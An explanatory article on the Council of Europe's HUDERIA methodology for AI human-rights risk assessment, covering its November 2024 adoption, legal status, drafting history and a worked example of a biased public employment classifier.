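# The Council of Europe's adoption of the HUDERIA methodology for AI risk and impact assessment, November 2024

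## What did the committee decide in November 2024, and what legal effect does it have?

On 28 November 2024 the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its full title is the *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). A ministry that plans to buy software for sorting benefit claims could use it, as could the company selling the software. The user analyses the system's context, consults the people the system may affect, assesses the possible harm, and plans how to reduce it.

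HUDERIA is guidance, not law. Its weight depends on the standing of the committee that adopted it and on its relation to a treaty that the committee had just finished negotiating.

### The Council of Europe and its treaty on AI

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states are also members, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers. They meet once a year, and their deputies do the Committee's work between those meetings. Specialised committees prepare texts under terms of reference set by the ministers.

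The CAI was one of these committees. Its predecessor, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), began examining in 2019 whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and the CAI took over in 2022 to draft and negotiate one. According to the Council of Europe, the 46 member states drafted the treaty with the EU, five observer states (including the United States, Canada and Japan) and six other non-member states, including Australia and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry also took part.

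The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a notice from CAIDP, a civil society group that later became an observer at the Council's AI committee (CAI). The Council opened the Convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the CAI's September plenary lists ten signatories that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU.

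The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party must declare whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them directly or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law. The treaty also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

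Article 16, the only article in Chapter V, is the provision most closely related to HUDERIA. It requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures should be stricter where harm is more severe or more probable, and should take account of the system's context and intended use and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake. The duty continues throughout a system's life and includes monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and again after a significant modification. Each party must also assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but the party decides whether to impose one.

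Article 16 specifies what a national risk framework has to cover, but not how to establish whether a particular system threatens anyone's rights. The CAI addressed this gap with a three-tier arrangement, which the Council of Europe sets out in the September report. The first tier is the general obligation in Article 16, the only binding one. The second is the HUDERIA Methodology, and the third is the HUDERIA Model, a more concrete set of lists, questions and tools.

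The Convention, which is the binding tier, is not yet in force. Under Article 30, five signatories must consent to be bound, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, becoming the first party (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

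The Convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed no second ratification as of 23 October 2026. Even if four more signatories had ratified that day, the waiting period would have run into late January, so the Convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. A single further ratification in November is a little harder to rule out. The latest acts on the Council of Europe's treaty pages in early December concerned sports events and television co-productions, which is weak evidence that there was none.

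The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. At least four more ratifications are therefore needed, including three from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, none of which belongs to the EU, which signed on behalf of its own 27 members. A Council of Europe leaflet therefore describes all G7 members as signatories, although France, Germany and Italy are not listed individually. In April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel reported efforts to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on the first meeting of the CAI's successor committee. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) shows that Switzerland's path to ratification was on the programme of a conference in Zurich in September.

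The United Kingdom and Norway have signed the Convention without ratifying it, and France has not signed in its own name. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly reported, in an update dated August 2025, that the Convention had passed the threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, with all three countries among the ratifying states.

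### The plenary of 26-28 November 2024

When the CAI met in Strasbourg for its 12th plenary, the treaty had been open for signature for less than three months, and the Methodology was the committee's main unfinished work. Its terms of reference required it to finish by the end of the year. Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain chaired the meeting. The committee had elected him in September to replace Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, who became vice-chair. Hanne Juncher, the director responsible for the rule of law in the Council's secretariat, reminded delegates of the plan to finish the Methodology at this meeting and continue with the more detailed Model during 2025.

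At its November 2024 session, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) "examined and adopted, as a legally non-binding sui generis tool", the draft Methodology, and instructed the secretariat to submit it to the Committee of Ministers "to be taken note of", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024). Its *List of Decisions* (2024), dated the day of the adoption, has the same wording. Neither document gives a vote count or mentions an objection.

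The CAI called HUDERIA *sui generis*, Latin for "of its own kind", which placed it outside the Council of Europe's established types of text, such as conventions, recommendations to member states and guidelines. Each of those types comes with expectations about who adopts it and what governments should do with it afterwards.

The text was final when it left the committee, although both documents still call it a "draft" in the instruction to send it to the ministers. The version that the Council of Europe published is dated 28 November 2024, has no "draft" in its title, and names the CAI as the body that adopted it on that day.

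The secretariat and three researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, then presented the Model's contents to delegates for the first time, along with a possible website to guide users through the process. David Leslie headed the institute's team. The committee discussed the Model but took no decision on its substance, and postponed its examination to 2025. The newly adopted Methodology therefore referred readers to resources that had not yet been adopted. Its footnotes mark several lists as still "to be elaborated and adopted by the CAI in 2025".

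The CAI's mandate would expire on 31 December 2025, and according to the Council of Europe's report, the committee discussed a proposal for a permanent steering committee on new and emerging technologies (CDNET). The list of decisions does not name CDNET. It says only that the committee stressed "the need for a continuation" of its standard-setting work and asked the secretariat to inform the Secretary General of the discussion. The power to create a successor lay with the ministers, who later established CDNET. It held its first meeting in April 2026, and Hernández Ramos was again elected chair.

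### Did the ministers take note of the Methodology or approve it?

In September 2024, CAI delegates agreed that the CAI would adopt the HUDERIA Methodology itself, "in view of the need to remain flexible", and that the Committee of Ministers would only take note of it. The CAI could instead have asked the ministers to adopt it, as they had adopted the Convention. The meeting report gives no reason for the flexibility, but a likely one is that the Methodology would have to be revised. In the same session, the secretariat and the Turing team had described the model as dynamic and in need of regular updating, and a committee can amend its own guidance more easily than a text the ministers have adopted.

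The ministers' deputies "took note" of the Methodology at their 1520th meeting, in February 2025, according to the Council of Europe's (2025) summary of their work that week. *HUDERIA*, a later Council of Europe web page, uses a different verb for what the deputies did.

| Date | Document | Wording on the ministers' role |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Council of Europe, report of the 11th plenary | the Committee of Ministers "would take note" |
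| 28 November 2024 | Council of Europe, list of decisions | "to be taken note of" |
| February 2025 | Council of Europe, summary of the deputies' meeting | "took note of" the adoption by the CAI |
| 2026 | Council of Europe, web page on HUDERIA | "approved the HUDERIA Methodology on 26 February 2025" |

When ministers take note of a text, they acknowledge receiving it without endorsing its contents, and it remains the work of the committee that wrote it. Approval would mean that representatives of all 46 governments had accepted the contents as their own. It would give HUDERIA more political authority, and would probably make it harder for the committee to change the text without the ministers' agreement. Neither step would make the Methodology binding.

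The evidence favours "took note", because the summary dates from the time of the meeting and matches what the CAI had asked for in November. The summary also distinguishes between adopting a text and taking note of it. The deputies *adopted* guidelines on prosecuting violent extremism and two recommendations to member states, one on the mental health of prisoners and one on landscape and health. They *took note* of HUDERIA, along with opinions from two consultative councils of judges and prosecutors, a report on the smuggling of migrants and a study on human rights and the environment. Strictly, they noted "the adoption" of the Methodology by the CAI, which is even further from a judgement on its contents.

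The web page is less reliable because it has apparently been only partly updated. It dates a ministerial action to February 2026, but a few paragraphs later it still describes the Model as something the CAI "plans to develop" in 2025. "Approved" is probably a loose description of the same event. A public body that cites HUDERIA should describe it as a text that the CAI adopted and the Committee of Ministers took note of.

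### Guidance without legal effect

The first page of HUDERIA's introduction describes it as "stand-alone, non-legally binding guidance" without legal effect. Nobody has to use it, and the committee did not intend it as an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention.

HUDERIA is a stand-alone document, not an annex or protocol to the Convention. A state that ratifies the Convention does not accept HUDERIA by doing so, and states and companies with no connection to the Convention are free to use the method. HUDERIA has no legal effect, so a government does not breach any legal obligation by ignoring it. A person harmed by an AI system cannot base a claim solely on the lack of a HUDERIA assessment. Completing every step of the method does not show that an organisation's system is lawful.

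The committee also excluded HUDERIA as an aid to interpreting the Convention, and this less obvious exclusion may have mattered most to governments. Treaties use general words, and lawyers who disagree about their meaning look to related documents. Article 16, for instance, calls for the perspectives of stakeholders "where appropriate", and one of HUDERIA's four elements is stakeholder engagement. Without the exclusion, a critic could argue that this element shows what Article 16 requires, and that a state with a lighter form of consultation is in breach. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) explains the Convention article by article and discusses Article 16 from paragraph 105.

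Parties to the Convention may use or adapt HUDERIA "in whole or in part", develop a new approach of their own, or keep the one they have. The EU, for example, undertook in the declaration accompanying its ratification to apply the Convention to private actors through its own AI Act, which already has rules on risk management and on assessing impacts on fundamental rights. One of HUDERIA's stated aims is compatibility with those rules and with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The secretariat and the Turing team explained to the CAI in September 2024 that Parties have this flexibility because domestic authorities know their own political, economic and social circumstances better and should have room to choose.

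The Methodology gives parties this latitude only if they comply with everything the Convention requires of them, including Chapter V's minimum standards for managing risks and impacts. For example, a party may adopt only HUDERIA's first element, the analysis of a system's context, but it would still have to meet every requirement of Article 16 and would need another way to provide the required monitoring and documentation. A party could also comply fully with Article 16 without using HUDERIA at all. This limit is theoretical for now, since Chapter V will impose no duties until the Convention enters into force.

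The Methodology does not prevent a national government from writing HUDERIA into its own rules, for example by requiring suppliers of AI systems to public bodies to follow it. The suppliers' obligation would then come from national law or the contract, not from the Council of Europe.

The public announcement was less careful on this point than the adopted text. In its press notice of 2 December 2024, *HUDERIA* (2024), the Council of Europe wrote that the methodology "requires regular reassessments" of an AI system and that this approach "ensures that the public is protected" from emerging risks. The Methodology itself places review over time in an element that offers "possible steps". An organisation that follows the whole method will reassess its systems regularly, but HUDERIA does not oblige it to do so, or to begin an assessment at all.

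## How was the methodology written, and what changed before it was adopted?

Work on HUDERIA began in early 2021, before the CAI existed. Under early plans, it would have been part of a treaty and given its users a set procedure for rating risk. The text that the CAI adopted in November 2024 is not part of a treaty and does not give users a set procedure.

### CAHAI's outline and the Turing Institute's proposal

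After CAHAI finished its feasibility study in December 2020, its Policy Development Group began working out how to assess the effects of AI systems. The Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), the group's provisional outline of 21 May, proposed using particular rights as proxies for democracy and the rule of law. Companies' existing methods for assessing their impact on human rights typically left these out. To judge a system's effect on democracy, for instance, an assessor would break freedom of expression into components, such as the freedom to receive information, and ask whether the system interfered with any of them.

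The outline had four steps. The assessor would identify the rights at stake, assess the impact on them, examine the mechanisms that could reduce the harm (complaint procedures, for example), and keep evaluating the system as it changed. The group doubted that every AI system needed all four steps, and recommended a full assessment only where an initial check showed a heightened risk. In data protection, companies assess their handling of personal data by many different methods and the results are hard to compare, so the group wanted guidance that would make the results of AI assessments more comparable.

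In an earlier draft with the same title, which the Council of Europe dated 11 March 2021, the group favoured weighing a system's benefits against its possible harm. The draft also included a rule from guidelines by the Conference of INGOs, the Council of Europe's body for non-governmental organisations: if a high risk could not be mitigated immediately, nobody should develop or use the system until effective measures existed. By May the group had moved the weighing of benefits out of the assessment and into a later decision on deployment. The CAI eventually moved it back into the assessment, and under the adopted text users compare benefits and risks during the first of its four elements.

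CAHAI's group asked the Alan Turing Institute to turn the outline into a working method. The institute delivered its proposal in September 2021 and published it after CAHAI's plenary that December. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) used the name HUDERIA for only one of four elements, the detailed impact assessment. The other three were a preliminary risk analysis and a process for consulting stakeholders, which came before it, and an "assurance case", which came after it. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a project has met goals such as safety and fairness.

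The preliminary analysis was a questionnaire with a template of about 130 pages. A project team would first summarize the system's purpose, setting and data, and the people and rights it might affect. The team would then answer questions in an interactive form, which would use simple conditional rules to generate a report from the answers. For each risk factor, the report would list specific actions for the team to take in the later assessment. It would also give a provisional risk level, so the team could judge how much consultation and risk management the project needed. The proposal included a Risk Index Number to express risk numerically.

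### The plan for a treaty annex

The CAI's secretariat took over the text in 2022, with the Turing team as advisers, and dropped the assurance case. The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (17 May 2022) made the context-based risk analysis (COBRA) a threshold test. Its questions would draw on European Court of Human Rights case law, and a system that did not appear likely to pose significant risks would need no further assessment.

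The secretariat planned to put the method in an appendix to the future treaty. Six weeks later the CAI's chair proposed a first treaty text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 11 obliged each party to adopt a methodology based on the appendix, which still contained only a title and the words "Under development". If an assessment under that methodology showed a significant risk, the party would have to require the system's providers and users to prevent or reduce it. For an unacceptable risk, domestic law would have to allow a moratorium or a ban.

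A full draft of the methodology became public in January 2023, when Statewatch, an organisation that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published it with the zero draft in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The secretariat had marked the draft methodology "confidential" and left it undated, but other documents indicate roughly when it was written. Delegates at the CAI's plenary in September 2022 heard only an outline and asked when they would receive the text, according to the Council of Europe's report of that meeting. On 4 November, the committee's Bureau, a small group of elected members, examined a draft in Venice and concluded that the methodology should be separate from the treaty, as the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022) records. The leaked draft still places the methodology in an annex. The secretariat therefore probably wrote it in the autumn of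 2022, before the Bureau's meeting, and it may be the draft that the Bureau examined.

### Who chooses the formula?

By the time of the leaked draft, the secretariat had dropped the idea of a common formula. It named scale, scope and likelihood as the three variables for rating a potential harm, and left the states that joined the treaty to decide how to combine them and whether to use numbers at all.

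The adopted text adds a fourth variable, reversibility. According to the Council of Europe, the choice of a qualitative, quantitative or mixed method rests with "the authorities or, where applicable, the AI project teams responsible for the system". In 2022 the choice of formula belonged to governments, but the adopted text allows a company to choose how to score its own product unless domestic rules settle the matter.

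A hypothetical case shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a team scores scale, scope and probability from 1 to 4 and leaves out reversibility. One system could wrongly deny asylum to a few people, and scores 4 for scale, 1 for scope and 2 for probability. Another could delay small tax refunds for many people, and scores 2, 3 and 2.

| Method of combining the scores | Asylum system | Refund system | Higher priority |
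|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| Multiplication | 8 | 12 | Refund system |
| Any score of 4 for scale counts as high risk | High risk | Not high risk | Asylum system |

The adopted text permits all three methods. It suggests that a method may consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many, but does not specify how to weigh one against the other. States and companies can therefore keep their existing risk procedures. However, this flexibility sacrifices the comparability that CAHAI's group had wanted in 2021, since two teams could agree on every fact about a system and still rate it differently.

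### The separation from the treaty

The Bureau's conclusion went to the full committee at its third plenary in January 2023. According to the Council of Europe's report of that meeting, the chair, Thomas Schneider, proposed negotiating the two texts separately, finishing the treaty by November 2023 and the methodology by the end of 2024. He also proposed the three-tier arrangement. The committee expressly endorsed only the idea of a stand-alone, non-binding methodology, but the secretariat later treated the whole three-tier plan as agreed, and the committee followed it.

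Schneider offered two options for the methodology's status. The Committee of Ministers could adopt it as a recommendation, which would bind member states politically but not legally, and every revision would have to go back to the ministers. Or the CAI could adopt it directly, which would give it less political weight but make it easier to revise. The CAI postponed the choice until September 2024, when it chose the second option for flexibility.

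Separating the methodology from the Convention removed the link between a HUDERIA rating and legal duties, leaving only the general duty in Article 16. Stoyanova (2025), a law scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiation documents and concluded that the Convention's concrete level of protection fell during the talks, including in its risk-based approach.

### The 2024 pilot

The secretariat proposed a trial of HUDERIA to the CAI's members on 7 June 2023, but the trial did not take place until June and July 2024. *Introducing the HUDERIA* (Pak, 2024), a presentation by the committee's legal and policy adviser, reported that seven states had volunteered. The Council of Europe's report of the September 2024 plenary lists them as Andorra, Moldova, the Netherlands, Ukraine, Canada, Israel and Japan. Each sent a team with a mix of specialisms. Five brought their own AI systems,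 existing or under development, and the Turing team supplied a mock case for the other two.

The programme began with a one-hour introduction, followed by four three-hour online workshops and then a feedback session that participants could attend in person or remotely. The organisers wanted to test the draft's ideas and processes, its practical usefulness, and its fit with standards industry already uses.

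Twelve hours of workshops can show whether officials and engineers understand the questions, which terms confuse them, and where the method duplicates procedures they already follow. Using real systems from five states made this a better test than invented examples alone. But the workshops were too short to show whether HUDERIA prevents harm, because that would require following systems in use and comparing them with similar systems not assessed with it. The workshops also could not test regular review over a system's lifetime. Because the teams were volunteers and had the method's designers on hand, the results are little evidence of how an ordinary agency or a small company would cope alone.

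The pilot tested an earlier version, too. Pak's July 2024 presentation describes five parts, with the impact mitigation plan and the "iterative requirements" as separate stages, and COBRA still rated risk by scale, scope and likelihood. The Turing team presented the pilot's outcomes to the CAI in September and said the new draft, CAI(2024)11, incorporated the feedback. The plenary report does not list the individual findings or the changes that resulted from them, so readers cannot judge from it how much the pilot improved the text.

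### The changes requested in September 2024

Delegates supported the new draft in general but found it hard to use. It combined general guidance with detailed tools, and they wanted a short core text with the rest in appendices. They also asked for many specific changes, most of which appear in the version adopted ten weeks later.

| Request in September 2024 | Result in the adopted text |
|---|---|
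| A core of 20-25 pages | 23 pages, with the detailed tools left for the HUDERIA Model |
| Only a brief description of documentation in the core | No separate section on the Project Summary Report |
| Clearer risk calibration and consistent terms | Four defined variables, with footnotes on synonyms such as "gravity" for scale, but no set way to combine them |
| Reconciliation of COBRA with threshold approaches | A triage step, in which a threshold is one option among several |
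| Guidance on rights that suits a global text | A footnote explaining that references to human rights treaties apply only to states that are parties to them |
| The "zero" question of whether to go ahead at all | Seven considerations under the heading "Zero questions" |
| Remedies aligned with Chapter IV of the Convention | Access to remedies as part of the Mitigation Plan |
| Possible additions on trigger events and monitoring | An "Iterative Review" covering changes in the system and in its surroundings |

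The CAI met the page limit partly by moving the lists of risk factors and the questions for choosing stakeholders into the Model, which was not yet finished. A project team would need both in its daily work.

The committee left a disagreement over thresholds unresolved, and the adopted text allows a threshold approach, calibration, or a combination of the two. A threshold approach, which the secretariat had planned in May 2022, separates systems that need a full assessment from those that do not. Calibration grades the risk and adjusts the effort to match.

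Delegates had wanted teams to answer the zero question, whether to proceed, based on the conclusions of the HUDERIA analysis. The adopted text instead has teams make an "initial determination" during triage, at the end of COBRA. A team can therefore abandon a bad project before spending much on it, but in the usual order it makes this first decision before consulting the people the system may affect.

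### Advice from civil society

In September 2022 the CAI restricted the treaty's Drafting Group to potential parties to the Convention, which excluded civil society groups. Statewatch, citing the news site Euractiv, said the United States had requested the restriction to keep countries' negotiating positions from becoming public. Six organisations asked the committee to reconsider, and it refused in January 2023. The dispute did not concern HUDERIA, which the full committee discussed with observers present. For HUDERIA, the Bureau had proposed a short questionnaire to reach stakeholders who had no seat in the committee.

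Two non-profit organisations, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, had advised CAHAI on the method much earlier, probably in late 2021. In their *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*, they supported the idea of HUDERIA, as had 81% of respondents to CAHAI's public consultation. But they warned that a developer could carry out an assessment in bad faith, to justify a system it had already decided to use. They proposed accountability to an outside "forum", a public body that would receive each assessment and could approve the product or demand changes. They also wanted the law to make assessments mandatory, independent assessors to conduct them, and vulnerable groups to have power over the outcome, such as a vote or a veto.

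The adopted text matches several of the two organisations' less demanding recommendations. It covers the whole life of a system, combines technical analysis with study of the social setting, sorts systems by risk, and gives particular attention to vulnerable groups. The Turing proposal of September 2021 already contained most of these features, so the match does not prove that the two organisations influenced the text.

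The CAI did not adopt the recommendations that would have limited a developer's control. HUDERIA is voluntary, and users may consider whether to consult stakeholders. If they do, they decide on the process themselves, and the people affected have no vote or veto. Users "should also consider" engaging outside experts, depending on the risks, and should publish their findings "where appropriate". Under accountability, the stakeholder engagement guidance assigns responsibility for mitigation measures to people or units "within the organisation". Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had wanted an outside public body to judge the assessment.

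## How does an assessment work, step by step?

A HUDERIA assessment has four elements: a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), a stakeholder engagement process, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Users of the methodology then repeat parts of the work in reviews for as long as the system is in use. COBRA logically comes first, but they may change the order or apply only some of the elements.

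Suppose a regional employment agency uses a machine-learning classifier to filter and rank about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public contracts. The case comes from the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which combines the Methodology with the COBRA Resources, the first finished part of the HUDERIA Model. It appears there only as an example of a "moderate" number of affected people, so the error rates here are fictional. Of the 10,000 applicants, 1,000 belong to a national minority. The classifier wrongly rejects 6% of these applicants and 3% of the other 9,000. A rejection is wrong if a careful caseworker would have shortlisted the person. Each year, the classifier therefore wrongly rejects 270 other applicants and 60 minority applicants, 30 more minority applicants than it would at a 3% error rate.

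### COBRA: scoping and risk factors

COBRA has four steps: scoping, analysis of risk factors, mapping of impacts, and triage. During scoping, the team describes the system's purpose, components, setting and data, and how much humans are involved. It also identifies the people the system may affect and makes a first list of who is responsible for what. Much of this is already in the project's business case or charter. What happens to a low-ranked application is crucial for the agency, because if no caseworker opens it, the classifier has in effect made the decision.

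The team then looks for risk factors, which are features of the system or its context that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. COBRA Resources A, B and C contain 34 questions about these factors: ten on the setting where the system will be used, 16 on its design and development, and eight on its deployment. Several are directly relevant to the agency.

| Item | What the team examines | What it might find at the agency |
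|---|---|---|
| A.1.2 | Whether the system has a high-impact function, whatever its sector | The classifier affects access to public jobs |
| A.4.1 | Whether the system may inherit past discrimination | Earlier hiring decisions, used as training data, favoured majority applicants |
| B.5.1 | Whether the data are representative, accurate and complete | The data contain few examples of minority applicants' careers |
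| B.6.5 | Whether performance measures go beyond accuracy | The overall rate of wrong rejections, 3.3%, hides the 6% rate in the minority group |
| C.4.1 | Whether operators understand the system's limits | Caseworkers do not know which applications it ranks badly |
| C.5.1 | How far the system operates without human control | Caseworkers approve the ranking without reading the files |

The last finding is an example of what the Council of Europe calls "illusory" oversight, in which a person nominally supervises a task that the system mostly performs. A team would miss this problem if it recorded only that there was a human reviewer.

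The Resources have no scoring system, so no number of worrying answers corresponds to a particular level of risk. The Council of Europe presents them as neither best practice nor minimum standards. The Methodology defines risk factors by their effect on the probability of harm and treats the number of people affected as part of a separate variable, scope. Item A.3.2 of the Resources blurs this distinction because it is about the number of people affected. A team that scored both A.3.2 and scope could count the same 10,000 applicants twice.

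### Mapping and rating the harm

In the third step, the team works out which rights the system may affect, and how. Resources F lists 35 domains in six sectors and matches each domain to areas of concern described in Resources E. For example, it matches public-sector employment (item 1(g)) to six areas: physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality, assembly and association, labour, and health and social security.

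A private recruitment firm would start from item 6(l), which describes the same activities, such as recruitment and performance management. But the list for that item is different. It includes physical liberty and education, and omits integrity, assembly and health. Nothing in the two descriptions explains the difference, so a team should use Resources F as a prompt rather than a complete list.

Resources E has 17 areas, each with a description, examples of AI-related risks and references to human rights treaties. Area 5, on equality, lists 17 protected characteristics, including association with a national minority. It explains that bias is likely to lead to discrimination when it relates to a protected characteristic and someone acts on the biased output. Both conditions hold if the agency rejects applicants based on the ranking. Area 12, on labour, mentions biased or opaque hiring decisions.

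The team records benefits as well as harms, partly because a system can distribute benefits unfairly. For example, faster hiring might mainly help applicants from majority groups.

Assessors next rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility (HUDERIA's term for remediability) and likelihood. In HUDERIA, the first three together make up severity. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) explains that these three come from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and that practitioners added likelihood.

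| Variable | Definition | At the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | Loss of a short contract, which is worse for someone with no other income |
| Scope | How many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and for how long | 330 wrong rejections a year, 60 of them in the minority group |
| Reversibility | How far those affected can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one | Good until the agency fills the post, poor afterwards |
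| Probability | How likely the harm is | 6% for a minority applicant, 3% for any other |

Even with exact figures, a team may disagree about the ratings. It could rate the probability as 6%, which is one minority applicant's risk of being wrongly rejected, or as near certainty, because the classifier will almost surely wrongly reject at least one of 1,000 such applicants every year. Scope depends partly on a group's "level of exposure", which the Council of Europe defines as the proportion of the group that the system harms. Six per cent is a small proportion, which suggests low exposure, but it is twice the rate for everyone else.

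Scale is even harder to express as a number. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the severity of harm to fundamental rights is difficult to measure, and several researchers have proposed ranked categories instead of monetary values. The agency could use such categories to rank the loss of one contract as more severe than a delay but less severe than the loss of a livelihood.

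The same wrongful rejection also falls under equality and labour. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) argues against adding up impacts on different rights, and against counting one impact twice, once under part of a right and again under the whole right. HUDERIA users rate each area separately but have no guidance on whether to add up the ratings.

### Harm to democracy and the rule of law

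Areas 16 and 17 of Resources E cover democracy and the rule of law, where a system can harm institutions as well as individuals. One example under democracy is an algorithm that screens political candidates. A candidate it wrongly excludes loses the chance to stand for office. Voters lose a choice, and the elected body may become less representative, even if no single voter can show a serious loss. A team that counted only the excluded candidates might record a scope of three people, which would leave out the harm to voters and the elected body.

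The adopted text suggests that teams rating these harms give particular attention to widespread and lasting effects on people, institutions and society. Resources E gives examples of risks to the rule of law, including risks to judicial independence, access to justice and the bodies that oversee the executive.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* argues that it is difficult to define a benchmark for the level of democracy or to quantify an AI system's effect on it. This objection is strong against a numerical index, such as the one in the Turing Institute's early proposal, but weaker against the adopted text, which lets a team describe the effect in words. A verbal rating still needs some basis for comparison, and Resources E provides only examples and a list of related rights, such as free elections and freedom of expression.

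The employment agency might overlook this part of the assessment because item 1(g) of Resources F does not include democracy or the rule of law. But the agency is a public body, and area 17 covers procedural fairness and accountability. If caseworkers cannot explain why the classifier rejected an applicant, that is a problem for the rule of law as well as for hiring.

### Triage and the zero questions

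At the end of COBRA, the team decides how much more of the assessment the system needs, to avoid putting low-risk systems through an onerous process. The team can stop there if the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or if the likely effects are insignificant. It can also stop if it decides to abandon the system as incompatible with human rights. If the possible effects are serious, completing the remaining elements may be justified.

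The Methodology sets no threshold for "significant" risk, so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the agency. The first might call the effects insignificant and end the assessment because the contracts are short, the classifier wrongly rejects only 3.3% of applicants, and people can apply again. The second might give more weight to the doubled error rate for a protected group applying for public jobs, and continue. Both teams would have followed the guidance, but only the second would go on to consult minority applicants, who might have changed the first team's mind.

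Legislation can narrow this discretion. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists high-risk uses in Annex III, with exceptions where the harm is limited.

To make the initial decision on whether to go ahead, the team judges whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks and, separately, whether its use is incompatible with human rights. The "zero questions" help with the first judgement. The agency would ask whether a classifier suits the problem, whether existing methods would work better, and whether the system would meet its needs. It would also consider fairness between groups, data quality, the resources available to reduce risks, and possible misuse.

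Existing methods matter because the team may focus on the *marginal* risk, the additional risk from introducing AI. Suppose caseworkers had previously wrongly rejected 8% of minority applicants. The classifier would then wrongly reject 20 fewer of them a year, so it would compare favourably with the old process. That would not settle the second judgement, because a system can discriminate less than its predecessor and still do so unlawfully. The zero questions contain no separate test for incompatibility, so the team would have to consult human rights law.

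### Stakeholder engagement

An agency that chooses to consult the people affected can follow five steps.

The team begins with a stakeholder analysis to identify the people the system may affect, especially those who are at disproportionate risk, are particularly vulnerable or have little influence over its design. At the agency, these include rejected minority applicants, who may not know that a classifier ranked them. Caseworkers and the public bodies that hire through the agency also have relevant knowledge.

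The team then carries out a "positionality reflection", in which members consider how their own background, education and institutional position affect what they notice. For instance, a team of permanent employees with university degrees might treat frequent gaps between jobs as a sign of unreliability, while someone who has lived on short contracts would be more likely to see them as normal. The exercise can help the team work out whom to ask about experiences its members lack.

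The team then sets objectives, chooses a method and carries out the consultation. The agency's objective might be to find out why the classifier ranks minority applicants lower. Error rates show the gap but not its cause, which could be an unfamiliar foreign certificate or a badly translated form. An online survey would miss applicants with poor internet access, so the agency might hold meetings with an interpreter. The Council of Europe was still revising its detailed guidance on engagement in spring 2026.

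The 2024 text also recommends giving participants enough information about the AI system for a "comprehensive understanding" of its possible effects. The Council of Europe's 2026 edition omits the reference to information about the system, and the rest of the passage is garbled. This looks like an editing error, but an agency that relied on the newer version could tell participants less.

### Risk and impact assessment

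In the third element, the team examines the harms identified so far more closely, which may be necessary only for systems that pose significant risks. The team first works out how each harm could occur and looks for harms it has missed. It then uses what it has learned to rate scale, scope, reversibility and probability again.

In the first step, the agency might discover that the classifier penalises gaps between jobs, which are more common among minority applicants. Job gaps would then act as a proxy for minority status, even if the data did not include ethnicity. In the Turing Institute's proposal, Leslie and colleagues grouped 20 prompts for this search under principles such as human dignity, so that a team could spot harms missing from its list. The adopted text keeps the search for missing harms but not the prompts.

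To assess scale, the team asks who would suffer most from each harm. Losing a three-month contract may inconvenience one applicant but cause another to lose their home. Reversibility also varies between people, because those with fewer resources usually need more help to recover.

The questions on scope include cumulative effects, which an assessment of one system in isolation can easily miss. The team considers whether:

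- other systems with similar functions could add to the harm;
- the system could reinforce long-standing disadvantages;
- it could contribute to wider damage, such as harm to the environment or public health.

Suppose two neighbouring agencies also use the classifier, with the same number of applicants and the same error rates. Together, the three agencies would make 180 wrongful rejections of minority applicants a year. If these affected 180 different people, the scope would triple. If the same 60 people applied to all three agencies, the number of people harmed would stay at 60, but the scale would rise because each person would lose three opportunities. Three separate assessments would each record only one lost contract per person.

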